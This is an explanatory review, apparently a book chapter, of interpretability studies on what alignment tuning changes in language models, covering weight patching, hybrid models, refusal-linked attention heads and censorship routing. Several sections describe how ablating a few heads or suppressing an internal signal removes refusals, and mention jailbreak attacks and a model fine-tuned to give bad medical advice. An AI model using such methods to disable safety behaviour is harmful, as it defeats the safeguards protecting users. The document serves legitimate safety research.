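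A clearly stronger effect from a head after tuning doesn't show that training changed the head itself, since the head may only be passing on a stronger signal from earlier layers. Cross-model activation patching can't distinguish these cases because the saved output already includes the effects of changes in earlier layers. Distinguishing them requires weight patching, which copies a component's weights from one checkpoint into another and lets the component compute its output there.

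## Telling what training changed from what the behaviour needs

A tuned model's behaviour can depend on a component whose weights hardly changed during tuning. An early example comes from Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two chat models released in 2023 that different developers tuned from the same base model, Llama-2-7B. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that these models need to refuse harmful requests.

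### Safety heads in two older chat models

To score an attention head, Zhou and colleagues gave the model a harmful request and recorded its next-token probabilities. They then disabled the head, recorded the probabilities again, and calculated the KL divergence between the two distributions. These models refuse in much the same words every time, so the researchers took a large divergence as a sign that the model was moving away from refusal. Another version of the score covers a whole set of requests by measuring how much disabling the head changes the model's internal representations of them.

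Disabling the highest-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests answered from 4 to 64 per cent in Llama-2 and from 27 to 55 per cent in Vicuna. Most of Llama-2's 1,024 heads had almost no effect when disabled alone. Llama-2's scores on ordinary reasoning tests fell only slightly without its safety heads, so the damage was fairly specific to refusal.

This is good evidence that refusal depends on certain heads, but it's less clear which ones. Two ways of disabling a head gave two lists of the ten most important heads in Llama-2, and the lists had very little in common.

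Zhou and colleagues then built a hybrid model with the base model's attention weights and all the tuned model's other weights. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the tuned model, so they concluded that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining. They also found that the most important heads in Llama-2 and Vicuna overlapped considerably, as we'd expect if both models inherited those heads from their shared base.

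So disabling one head can remove much of the refusal, but restoring every head's base-model weights removes very little. Similarly, the advice of the invented model that tells people to see a doctor depended on a head that training hadn't changed. The heads in the hybrid may still behave differently than they did in the base model, even with the same weights, because the residual stream they read includes the output of the tuned feed-forward blocks.

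The scoring of replies is a weak point. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of the listed words or phrases, some as common as "However" and "responsible". They also counted very short or repetitive replies as harmless. A hybrid that had partly broken down could therefore be scored as safe, and they report no test of how well it handled ordinary requests. Disabling the important heads within the hybrid would also help. If refusal collapsed there too, that would show that the hybrid's refusals depend on the base versions of those heads.

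Ablation can also mislead when researchers use it to imitate training, because it only removes things and can't reproduce signals that training adds. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reports that DPO makes a model less toxic partly by adding signals that counteract toxicity. It also reports that only 31.8 per cent of the reduction comes from another proposed mechanism, switching off the feed-forward neurons that promote toxic text.

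### The two-by-two comparison

The hybrid is one of four models that a researcher can build from two sets of attention weights and two sets of remaining weights. The numbers in this invented example are how many of 100 harmful requests each model refuses.

| | Other weights from the base model | Other weights from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the base model | 5 | 85 |
| Attention from the tuned model | 60 | 95 |

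Training raised refusals from 5 to 95. Tuning the attention weights adds 55 refusals if the other weights are still those of the base model, but only 10 if they are already tuned. Attributing 10 of the 90 extra refusals to attention is therefore as correct as attributing 55, because the effect of attention depends on the other weights.

Let $S_{AO}$ be the number of refusals, where $A$ gives the source of the attention weights and $O$ the source of the others, with $b$ for base and $t$ for tuned. The interaction between the two sets of changes is

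$$I = S_{tt} - S_{tb} - S_{bt} + S_{bb}$$

In the example, the interaction is 95 − 60 − 85 + 5 = −45. A negative interaction means the two sets of changes partly duplicate each other, so either can produce many of the same refusals. A positive interaction means their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Zhou and colleagues ran the hybrid with base attention and compared it with the tuned model. They don't report the reverse hybrid, with tuned attention and the base model's other weights. Suppose we knew only the other three numbers in the example. The missing one could have any of these values, among others:

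| Refusals by the reverse hybrid | Effect of tuned attention on its own | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The attention changes help only if the other weights have changed too |
| 15 | 10 | The attention changes add the same amount either way |
| 60 | 55 | The attention changes can produce most of the refusals without the others |

The hybrid with base attention refuses 85 requests in all three cases. This only shows that a model can do most of its refusing without the changes to its attention weights once the rest of the network has changed. If the reverse hybrid refused no more often than the base model, the attention changes would not increase refusal on their own, and the case for crediting the other weights would be much stronger. If it refused often, training would have produced refusal in both the attention weights and the other weights, and it would be misleading to claim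 that attention's role comes mainly from pretraining.

The size of the change to be explained also depends on the base model's score. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, which had never had safety training, safety instructions and a few example exchanges, and it then answered almost no harmful requests. With that prompt, training would hardly increase refusals, leaving little change to divide between attention and everything else. All four models therefore need the same prompts, and the split may differ between prompt formats.

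### Components that hold the change and components that carry it

Swapping all the attention weights at once can't isolate the effect of a single component. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, made the same kind of swap for one attention head or feed-forward neuron at a time. They distinguish "source carriers", whose own changed weights help produce a new signal, from components that collect the signal and pass it on.

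A head's output depends on both its weights and its input. Let $f(W, x)$ be the output of a head with weights $W$ and input $x$, and let 0 stand for the base model and 1 for the tuned one. Then

$$f(W_1,x_1) - f(W_0,x_0) = [f(W_1,x_0) - f(W_0,x_0)] + [f(W_1,x_1) - f(W_1,x_0)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the head's weights while keeping its old input. The second is the effect of the new input, which comes from earlier components. Cross-model activation patching inserts both effects, whereas weight patching puts $W_1$ into the base model and so inserts only the first.

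Suppose, for simplicity, that a head multiplies the strength of its input by a single weight. Training raises the weight from 1 to 2, and changes in earlier layers raise the input from 1 to 3.

| Weight | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| base (1) | base (1) | 1 |
| tuned (2) | base (1) | 2 |
| base (1) | tuned (3) | 3 |
| tuned (2) | tuned (3) | 6 |

Activation patching raises the base model's output from 1 to 6, so the head appears responsible for the whole change. Weight patching raises it only to 2, but putting the old weight back into the tuned model would lower the output from 6 to 3, a loss of 3 of the 5 points that training added. Weight patching into the base model can therefore understate the importance of a change that mainly amplifies other changes.

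Sun and colleagues applied the method to following instructions about form, such as writing a reply entirely in capital letters. A single next token says little about whether a model will keep to such an instruction, so they constructed an internal measure:

1. Run the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it.
2. At each layer, average the difference between the two residual streams at a chosen position. This gives a direction, $v$, that represents the instruction.
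3. Add each layer's direction to the base model, and keep the layer whose direction best restores the behaviour.

For a model $M$ and a prompt $x$, the measure $F(M,x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and the model's state at that layer and position. The effect of a component $c$ is then the share of the gap between the two models that its tuned weights close, averaged over prompts:

$$E_w(c) = \operatorname*{average}_x\;\frac{F(M_{\text{base}} \text{ with } c\text{'s tuned weights},\,x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\,x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},\,x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\,x)}$$

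The corresponding score for activation patching, $E_a(c)$, is computed by replacing the component's output instead of its weights. A head with an $E_a$ of 0.4 and an $E_w$ of 0.05 would be important mainly for the information it passes on.

Sun and colleagues estimated that testing every neuron this way in Llama-2-13B would take about 1.8 million seconds, or 20 days. They therefore approximated the effects by multiplying the change in each weight by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that weight, which took 28 seconds. This assumes that weight changes affect $F$ linearly, as attribution patching assumes for activation changes. The approximation and the exact calculation agreed on 80 per cent of the top 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, but on only 53 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 49 per cent in Llama-2-13B. The approximate neuron rankings for the larger models are therefore quite rough, and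 exact calculations would be needed to confirm them.

### What weight patching found

Sun and colleagues compared these three Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions on six tasks from IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark. In their main example, the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out heads and neurons in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two lists.

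Further tests on the same task fit the distinction between source carriers and components that pass a signal on. Disabling a few of the heads that activation patching picked out sharply reduced performance, but giving the base model the tuned versions of those heads restored little of it. Disabling the early neurons reduced performance even more, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour. The heads seem to be necessary for processing a signal that comes from changes to earlier neurons.

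The tuned model's important heads also attended much more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model. A comparison of attention patterns would have flagged these heads as changed by training. If Sun and colleagues are right, much of that difference came from the heads' inputs.

The same could be true of the heads that carry a user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B, which Chen and colleagues found had stronger effects after tuning. Nobody seems to have tested this by swapping the heads' weights.

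Sun and colleagues also traced the signal backwards from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply it. On average, about 35 per cent of these neurons were also found directly by weight patching. The two lists are not fully independent, because both rank neurons by multiplying weight changes by gradients, and those gradients come from the same internal measure. A neuron that strongly affects the measure through one of these heads is therefore likely to rank high on both lists.

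The comparison between heads and neurons is also uneven, because the researchers swapped all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices. They left out the key and value matrices because grouped-query attention shares these between heads. If training changed a head mainly by altering its value matrix, which affects what the head copies, this test would miss the change. Some of the heads that seem only to pass on a signal may therefore hold more of the change than their scores indicate. Swapping a whole group of heads, including the shared matrices, would test this, although it couldn't attribute the change to a single head.

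Neurons in the later layers were also necessary and largely sufficient for the behaviour. Sun and colleagues' measure can only detect the effects of components up to the layer where they read it, so they scored later components by how closely the model's next-token probabilities matched the tuned model's. Training appears to have changed both how the model forms an internal signal for the instruction and how it turns that signal into text.

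These changes involve many neurons. No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a relatively small group could make it collapse abruptly. When the researchers gave the base models the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons by weight patching, the models recovered a substantial part of their instruction following, though 5 per cent is a lot in a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The important neurons also differed between tasks, and a set of 2,000 chosen for one task usually helped most on that task.

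Sun and colleagues chose the six tasks because a single direction could restore the behaviour well enough in each. For the rest of IFEval, the directions were too weak. The results may therefore describe instructions that models represent in an unusually simple way. Even for these six tasks, a source carrier is only a head or neuron whose new weights help, and they say it shouldn't be taken as the final origin of a capability.

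Despite these problems, the weight-patching results and the hybrid model agree. Both behaviours, refusal in one case and following instructions about form in the other, depend heavily on attention heads whose own weight changes seem to explain little of what training achieved. Neither experiment tests the heads' new weights fully enough to rule out a larger role for those changes.

### A middle layer in Llama-3.2-1B

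Another way to locate the effects of tuning is to transplant the state of a whole layer. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 prompts, each with one reply that human raters had preferred and one they had rejected. For each model, he measured the margin between the two replies:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{preferred reply}) - \log p(\text{rejected reply})$$

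Chaudhury then ran the base model with one layer's states replaced by those from the tuned model. The margin grew most when he replaced layer 8 of 16, while replacing early or late layers had little effect. Inserting random noise or the base model's own states changed almost nothing. He concludes that alignment is concentrated in the middle of the network.

This is activation patching on a larger scale, so it has the same limitation. The tuned model's state at layer 8 contains everything the layers up to that point have written. A large effect there shows that the rest of the base model can use that state, but not that training changed layer 8 more than any other layer.

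The small effect in the late layers is puzzling. If the patch replaces the entire residual stream, as the paper's description suggests, then after patching the last layer, only the final conversion to logits still comes from the base model. The effect there should therefore be close to the whole difference between the two models' margins. If that effect is small, the tuned model favours the preferred replies only slightly more than the base model does, if at all, and the peak at layer 8 may come from joining the first half of one network to the second half of another. The reverse patches, from base to tuned, also changed the margin very little, which fits this explanation.

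Chaudhury supports the conclusion with a LASSO regression, which predicts an outcome from several variables and sets the coefficients of the less useful ones to zero. He used the distance between the two models' states at each layer to predict how much patching would raise the margin. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, −0.18, so the margin tended to rise less on prompts where the two models' states at that layer were further apart. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference at layer 8 is what makes the model aligned. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related variables and drop the rest, and distances at neighbouring layers are probably closely related.

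The paper calls the tuned model "DPO" in its figures but describes its training as supervised fine-tuning, so the effect can't be attributed to preference training in particular. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study is limited, with one pair of models and 80 prompts. The result is a reason to look at the middle layers of other models, but it doesn't establish that alignment is localised even in the model tested.

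### Repairing a model with 17 heads

In an exploratory experiment posted online, one researcher tried smaller transplants with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of it fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Both are tuned models in the sense used here, so the experiment concerns what narrow fine-tuning does to an already aligned model. The researcher searched for a small set of components whose outputs in the original model would repair the bad-advice model, and arrived at 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

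A language model then rated answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version had written them.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with 17 heads' outputs from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model with three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The repair is too large to be chance, even with so few questions, but the difference between 27 and 30 safe answers could easily be due to chance. On a separate multiple-choice test, the chosen heads moved the model towards the safe answer by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But the chosen heads also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so part of their effect may have little to do with medicine.

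The experiment copied the outputs of these 17 heads and left their weights alone, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuning damaged the heads themselves. According to the write-up, the fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights in the feed-forward blocks. If it changed nothing else, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models, and swapping those weights would repair nothing. The write-up isn't entirely clear on this, because the search first kept the 200 components that the fine-tuning had changed most, and unchanged heads would have been unlikely to be among them. Either way, the components that had changed most weren't the ones that most affected behaviour, and the correlation between the two rankings was slightly negative (−0.17).

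The researcher also claims that the bad behaviour is easy to remove but hard to install. To test this, the researcher added a single direction to the clean model's residual stream. The researcher did not copy the bad model's 17 heads into the clean model, which would be the true reverse of the removal, and says that doing so could change the conclusion.

A similar repair worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. It barely worked until the researcher loosened a limit on how much the search could affect the science questions. The whole experiment used one random seed, so its exact numbers may not hold up. It is best read as an example of how far from the site of the training change a repair can work.

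### Mismatched parts

A hybrid network was never trained as a whole, so a transplanted component may work badly just because the states it receives, or the later layers that use its output, differ from those in its own model. If a hybrid loses a behaviour, the missing weights may have held what training taught the model, or the combined parts may be incompatible.

Successful transplants are easier to interpret than failed ones. A mismatch between the parts is unlikely to make a model write sensible refusals or good medical advice, so when a behaviour survives or appears in a hybrid, we can usually learn something about the transplanted part. This doesn't hold when a breakdown can be mistaken for the behaviour, as it could when short and repetitive replies counted as safe.

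Models tuned from the same base are usually fairly compatible. In the 17-head experiment, the two Qwen models chose the same most likely token 83 per cent of the time on questions unrelated to medicine. The researcher doubted that the method would work after full fine-tuning, which changes the original weights. But the head outputs that Prakash and colleagues moved from the fully fine-tuned FLoat-7B into LLaMA-7B worked well, whereas several of the models in *Same Targets, Different Computation* were poorly compatible with their base. Researchers therefore have to test compatibility for each pair of models.

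One test is to swap a similar amount of weights in the same layers, chosen so that they shouldn't affect the behaviour. If the model gets worse at ordinary requests after either swap, mismatch is probably doing some of the damage. Another is to move the weights part of the way, using

$$W = (1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1$$

and raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If fluency holds up throughout and only the behaviour of interest changes, mismatch is less of a worry. Chaudhury mixed activations in this way and found that the margin rose steadily with the share taken from the tuned model. A sudden change is harder to interpret, since the early neurons in the weight-patching experiments also had abrupt effects as a group.

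### The order of the swaps

When changes interact, the credit each part gets depends on the order in which a researcher swaps them in. In the two-by-two example, swapping in the tuned attention weights first credits attention with 55 of the 90 extra refusals and the other weights with 35. Swapping in the other weights first credits them with 80 and attention with 10. Averaging the two orders credits attention with 32.5 and the other weights with 57.5, but averaging is only a convention, as it was for dividing a change in a head's output between its pattern and its values.

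Three components have 6 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so a researcher would have to average over a random sample of them. It helps to report the range as well as the average. If a component adds about 20 refusals in every order, the credit given to it is fairly reliable. If it adds 40 in half of the orders and none in the other half, its average is also 20, but its contribution depends entirely on other changes.

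Searches that build up a set of components one at a time have the same problem. In the 17-head experiment, the search kept a component only if adding it improved on the set chosen so far. It would keep whichever of two redundant heads it tried first, so a head's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

Layers run in sequence, so swapping an early layer also changes the input to every later one. Suppose a researcher replaces layers with their tuned versions from the bottom of the network upwards. A late head already receives tuned input when its weights are replaced, and in the multiplication example its new weight would add 3 to the output. If the researcher works from the top down, the head still receives its old input at that point, and the same new weight adds only 1. A chart of credit by layer can therefore look quite different depending on the order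 of replacement, even though the two models being compared are the same.

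## How detected content leads to refusal

A model must detect a request's topic before it can refuse the request because of that topic. In two papers from 2026, Frank argues that detecting sensitive content and choosing a response to it are separate steps. The second step, policy routing, can lead to a refusal, an evasive reply, a slanted account or an ordinary answer. If this is right, two models could detect a topic equally well but respond to it differently. Alignment training could also change how a model responds to a topic without changing how well it detects the topic.

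### Similar detection, different responses

The first paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, uses topics that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. These topics are a convenient test because developers in different countries treat them differently. In four models, linear probes distinguished sensitive prompts from controls with 93.8 to 99.0 per cent accuracy on material they were not trained on. Frank also asked the models the same sensitive questions in Chinese, and human reviewers classified 32 replies from each model. For half of the 128 replies, Frank had suppressed an unrelated internal signal as a control, which did not change the amount of propaganda.

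| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 94 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 34 |
| GLM-4-9B | 88 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 34 | 9 | 59 | 0 | 19 |

*Percentage of replies of each kind. A reply can count under more than one heading.*

Two reviewers agreed perfectly on which replies were refusals and fairly well on which were propaganda, but much less on which were evasive. Phi's 59 per cent is therefore less certain than Qwen's 94 per cent. Even so, the models responded very differently to content that probes could detect in all of them.

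The probe scores are meaningful only because they were measured on unseen prompts, as the earlier example with shuffled labels showed. But a probe trained on five questions about Tiananmen may classify a sixth correctly just by recognising the name. Frank therefore left one whole category out of training at a time, so that a probe trained on Tibet and Hong Kong, for example, was tested on questions about Tiananmen.

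The prompts in the second paper, *How Alignment Routes*, leave open whether the probe detects sensitive content or only references to China. Frank matches "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?", but these questions differ in country as well as in sensitivity. A probe that had learned only to detect references to China would therefore do well even on a category it had never seen. Harmless questions about China would separate the two explanations, and a small test on Qwen3-8B, with 17 prompts, provides some of this evidence. The same keyword gave different probe scores in different contexts, with a weak signal when the question was about tourism. The score alone didn't determine how the model responded, which is what we'd expect if a second step follows detection.

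Alignment training may not have caused the differences between the four models, because they come from different developers, who also pretrained them on different text. A model pretrained on a lot of Chinese state media might repeat that media's account of Tiananmen even before alignment training.

Comparing one model's responses in two languages avoids this problem. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the same developer as GLM-4, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English. In Chinese, it refused some questions on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, so missing knowledge can't explain the refusals.

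Frank also cites Yi-1.5-9B, in which probes detected political content although the model refused none of the English prompts and only 6.2 per cent of the Chinese ones. Frank calls this detection without routing. But the human reviewers also found no refusals among the Chinese replies from Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, and most of those replies were propaganda, so a low refusal rate can't show that a model has no policy on a topic.

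The paper's other evidence comes from interventions that suppress the internal signal for political sensitivity. Frank concludes that this removed the censorship in GLM, DeepSeek and Phi and left their knowledge intact. But that conclusion rests on only 32 replies from the three models, among which the number of accurate replies rose from 15 to 17 and the number of evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention stopped the refusals, but 39 per cent of the replies then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The sensitivity signal in Qwen3-8B therefore seems to be mixed up with the model's knowledge of the topic, which makes the two steps harder to separate in the model that the second paper studies most closely.

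### The proposed gate and amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* looks for the attention heads that carry out policy routing. It proposes that a "gate" head in the middle of the network reads the detected content and writes a signal to the residual stream, and that "amplifier" heads in later layers strengthen this signal until it affects the response. In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate is in layer 17, just after the layers where the detection signal forms, and the main amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23.

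The heads' attention patterns fit these roles. According to an earlier version of the paper, the gate attends mostly to the politically relevant word in a sensitive prompt and to punctuation in the matched control. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, as if responding to a signal already in the stream.

Frank applied four tests to Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs of prompts. The political pairs cover 15 topics. Another set matches harmful requests, mostly from the HarmBench benchmark, with harmless requests of similar structure.

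The first test was direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head adds directly to the score of a refusal relative to an answer. Qwen's gate ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads. Frank tried four ways of choosing the tokens that stand for refusing and answering, and the gate never ranked higher than 277th. The highest-ranking heads were in the last eight layers. The gate's low rank is consistent with the proposal, because a gate that works by triggering other heads would add little to the score directly.

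In the second test, Frank weakened the part of each head's output that distinguishes sensitive prompts from controls, and measured how much this raised the probability of the continuation the model had written for the control prompt. In Phi and Gemma, the head with the largest effect became the model's proposed gate. In Qwen, the head with the largest effect was one of the amplifiers, and Frank took the top ten heads on to the next test.

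### The interchange test

The third test, which Frank calls interchange, is activation patching between the two prompts in a pair. It replaces a head's output at every token of one prompt with its output from the other. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average negative log-probability, per token, of the control's continuation when it follows prompt $p$. A higher value means that the continuation is less likely. With $s$ for the sensitive prompt and $c$ for the control, the gap between them is $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$, and

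$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s \text{ with the head's output from } c)}{G}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c \text{ with the head's output from } s) - \ell(c)}{G}$$

The paper averages each numerator over all the pairs and divides the result by the average gap. A head that scores on both measures is a candidate gate, because its output can start the routing, while one that scores only on necessity is a candidate amplifier.

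Qwen's gate had a necessity of 1.13 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.34 per cent, the strongest combination of the ten heads tested. A necessity of 1.13 per cent means that inserting the control output would close a gap of 2 by about 0.023. The corresponding necessity was 3.4 per cent in Phi and 8.4 per cent in Gemma. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the Qwen effects 10,000 times, and no reversal matched the gate's combined score, even when the comparison used the best of the ten heads each time. The effect is tiny but very unlikely to be chance. The test left out the other 1,142 heads, so one of them could be stronger.

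The measure can also pick up topic information unrelated to refusal, which better statistics can't fix. If the control prompt is about the Berlin Wall, for example, its continuation is unlikely to follow a question about Tiananmen, whether or not the model has a policy on Tiananmen. A head that only carries the place name from the question would make that continuation more likely when its output is swapped in from the control prompt, so it would get a necessity score. The reverse swap would likewise give it a sufficiency score. Some of the gate's already small effect may therefore come from ordinary information about the topic.

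This matters most in Qwen, which didn't refuse most of the political prompts. An automated classification of its replies to 120 prompts found refusals on all eight about Tiananmen, one of the eight about Falun Gong, and none of the other 104. In another set of Qwen's replies to the same prompts, two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals. The interchange scores in Qwen therefore mostly describe how it gives one answer instead of another, and are weaker evidence of how it comes to refuse.

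A broader intervention links the detection signal more closely to refusal. When Frank weakened that signal in the residual stream, Qwen stopped refusing the Tiananmen prompts. Adding the signal to the control prompts made Qwen refuse up to three quarters of them for two of the topics. For Hong Kong and Falun Gong, Qwen refused none of them, but its replies became slanted. These figures are rough because each topic had only eight prompts, but they suggest that the same signal can lead to different responses. They don't show that the gate head passes the signal on.

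### What happens when the gate is removed

If the gate triggers the amplifiers, removing it should weaken them. In the fourth test, Frank therefore set the gate's output to zero and measured the change in each later head's direct contribution to refusal. Frank estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 120 pairs.

| Model | Later heads tested | Weaker | No clear change | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
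| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the gate reduced the contribution of five heads in Qwen by 5 to 26 per cent, although the reductions for two of them were barely distinguishable from zero. In Phi, it reduced the contribution of three heads by 6 to 16 per cent. One later head in each model grew stronger, so the gate doesn't affect all of them in the same direction. The amplifiers kept most of their contribution, so they must get much of their signal from elsewhere.

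As a control, Frank removed ten random heads at similar depths in Qwen, one at a time, using 20 of the pairs.

| Head removed in Qwen3-8B | Average weakening of the amplifiers |
|---|---|
| Proposed gate | 10.51% |
| Ten random heads, average | 3.91% |
| Ten random heads, largest | 7.66% |

The gate had a larger effect than any of the ten random heads, but a head chosen at random would also rank first about one time in eleven. We would also expect removing an arbitrary head to produce more than a third of the gate's effect. The paper describes this control as exploratory and does not repeat it in Phi or Gemma.

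In Gemma, Frank also measured two heads in layers before the gate. These heads can't receive anything from the gate, which makes them an accidental control, but their measured contributions changed anyway. This is probably because the residual stream is rescaled before the output, which also produced some of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured. The two earlier heads changed much less than the two weakened later heads, so rescaling probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could explain some of the weakening in all three models.

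Attention heads may not be the main route to refusal. In Qwen, the feed-forward blocks supplied about 23 per cent of the direct contribution to refusal across the full set of political prompts, and about 61 per cent on prompts about a single topic. On one internal measure, swapping the output of a whole feed-forward layer had several times the effect of swapping the gate's output, although the comparison is somewhat uneven because a feed-forward layer is far larger than one head. The gate's effect stayed about the same size on prompts where the feed-forward share was high, so the two routes seem to coexist.

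### From internal effects to refusals

A head can affect other heads without affecting the model's reply. Frank checked this in Phi by generating 720 replies to 120 prompts under six conditions. Human raters judged 33 replies from each condition without knowing which condition a reply came from.

| Condition in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 33 |
| Intervention on the gate alone | 32 |
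| Intervention on a group of ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| Intervention on a mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Intervening on the gate alone left refusal almost intact. Some redundancy would explain this, as in the hypothetical case of two heads that can each produce the full score. A simpler explanation is that refusal started well ahead of answering. Suppose it leads by 5 logits, and the heads that depend on the gate supply 2 of these. If removing the gate reduces those heads' contribution by 15 per cent, the lead falls only to 4.7 logits, and the model still refuses. Either way, the term "gate" is misleading if it suggests that nothing gets through when the gate is closed.

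Fifteen prompts had a rated reply both with and without the intervention on the group of ten heads. For eleven of them, the reply changed from a refusal to something else, and none changed the other way, which is very unlikely to be chance. Phi's refusals therefore depend on attention heads collectively.

It is less clear that they depend on these heads in particular. None of the six conditions intervened on ten random heads, so we don't know how much damage that would do. The larger mixed group had a smaller effect, which suggests that the choice of heads matters as well as their number. The raters judged only whether a reply was a refusal, so confused and helpful replies would both have counted as non-refusals. Frank decided on the set of 198 replies only after one rater had worked through much of the material, although he did not select them based on their content or ratings.

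In Gemma, by contrast, intervening on a whole band of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, according to an automatic check. Yet Gemma's gate had the highest necessity of any model in the paper. A strong result on the interchange test is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's refusals depend on the heads the test identifies.

Frank also tested whether an internal measure could predict individual refusals in Phi. The measure was how far an intervention moved the model's internal state along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Frank compared it with the human label for 96 of the replies written under an intervention. The correlation was 0.43 across all the interventions, but after removing the average differences between interventions it was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Interventions that moved the internal state further also stopped more refusals,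 but within a given intervention, the size of the movement did not predict which requests the model would refuse. The second correlation is rather uncertain because nearly all the replies under three of the five interventions had the same label. Frank sensibly does not use the internal measure as a substitute for reading replies.

### From twelve models to three

The claims in *How Alignment Routes* have become narrower since its first versions. In an older abstract, which the machine-learning conference ICML still lists, Frank reports the same gate-and-amplifier pattern in twelve models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The current version claims a full analysis of only three models. In the other nine, Frank screened for candidate heads but did not remove a gate to see what happens to later heads or check the effect on written replies.

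For each model, the screen selects the head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency. Some head will always have the highest sum, so finding a candidate in all twelve models is no evidence that they share a mechanism. A head can also be selected when one of the two values is negative. In Llama-3.3-70B, the selected head had a necessity of 2.0 per cent but a slightly negative sufficiency, so it doesn't meet the paper's definition of a gate.

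In Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the candidate head is in the last layer. It has no later heads to trigger, so it can't be a gate in the paper's sense. The candidate in Llama-3.2-3B also depended on the sample. It was a head in layer 13 when Frank used 16 pairs of prompts and one in layer 27 with 120 pairs.

Details in the current version make two other results from the earlier version look weaker. The earlier version counted three of five amplifiers in Gemma as weakened by the gate's removal, but one of those three came before the gate. It also reported that the ten highest-ranking heads in Qwen's interchange test stayed the same under resampling, which is expected if the test included only ten heads, as the current version says.

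The older abstract also says that the circuit "relocates" between generations of a model family. In the Qwen family, the earlier version found that at most two of the top 20 heads were the same from one generation to the next. But Alibaba pretrained each generation separately, so heads with the same number need not correspond, and the low overlap does not show that the circuit moved. The current version no longer assumes that heads correspond across generations.

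### Neither paper compares a base model with its tuned version

The first paper's title describes routing as learned, and its discussion attributes the learning to post-training. Testing this would require comparing a base model with a tuned version of it, which neither paper does. Frank lists one base model in the first paper, Llama-3.2-3B, and uses it only for probing. The nine models screened in the second paper also include a Llama-3.2-3B, but Frank doesn't specify whether it is the base or the tuned version.

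The two papers therefore locate a possible mechanism in tuned models but do not show what training changed. In the terms used earlier, they support dependence claims of varying strength, but no difference or attribution claims. Alignment training might have created the gate, or the gate might equally have carried information about political or harmful content in the base model, with training changing only how later components respond. Zhou and colleagues' Llama-2 hybrid makes the second possibility plausible, because it used the base model's attention weights and still refused nearly as often as the tuned model.

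A first test would be fairly easy because base versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B are publicly available, and the interchange test doesn't require a model that refuses, since it scores only the continuation of the control prompt. If the same head scored about as highly in the base model, either pretraining had already produced the gate or the score mostly reflects ordinary information about the topic. A score near zero would be good evidence of recruitment. Swapping the head's weights between the two models could then show whether the change was in the head itself.

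### Training that spreads refusal across more heads

Refusal can also be studied by changing how a model is trained. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly disabled attention heads during training to stop models from relying on a few of them for safety. They started from four models that already had safety training, and trained each one on its own recorded responses to 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. For the harmful instructions, they disabled each head with a probability of one half at each step, so the model had to learn to refuse with changing sets of heads. They left all the heads on for the harmless instructions.

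After this training, disabling heads made the models unsafe much more gradually than before, which suggests that refusal depended less heavily on a few of them. The models also became much more resistant to four automated attacks that try to make a model answer harmful requests. Another model judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies under attack, before | Harmful replies under attack, after |
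|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38–100% | 0–0.7% |
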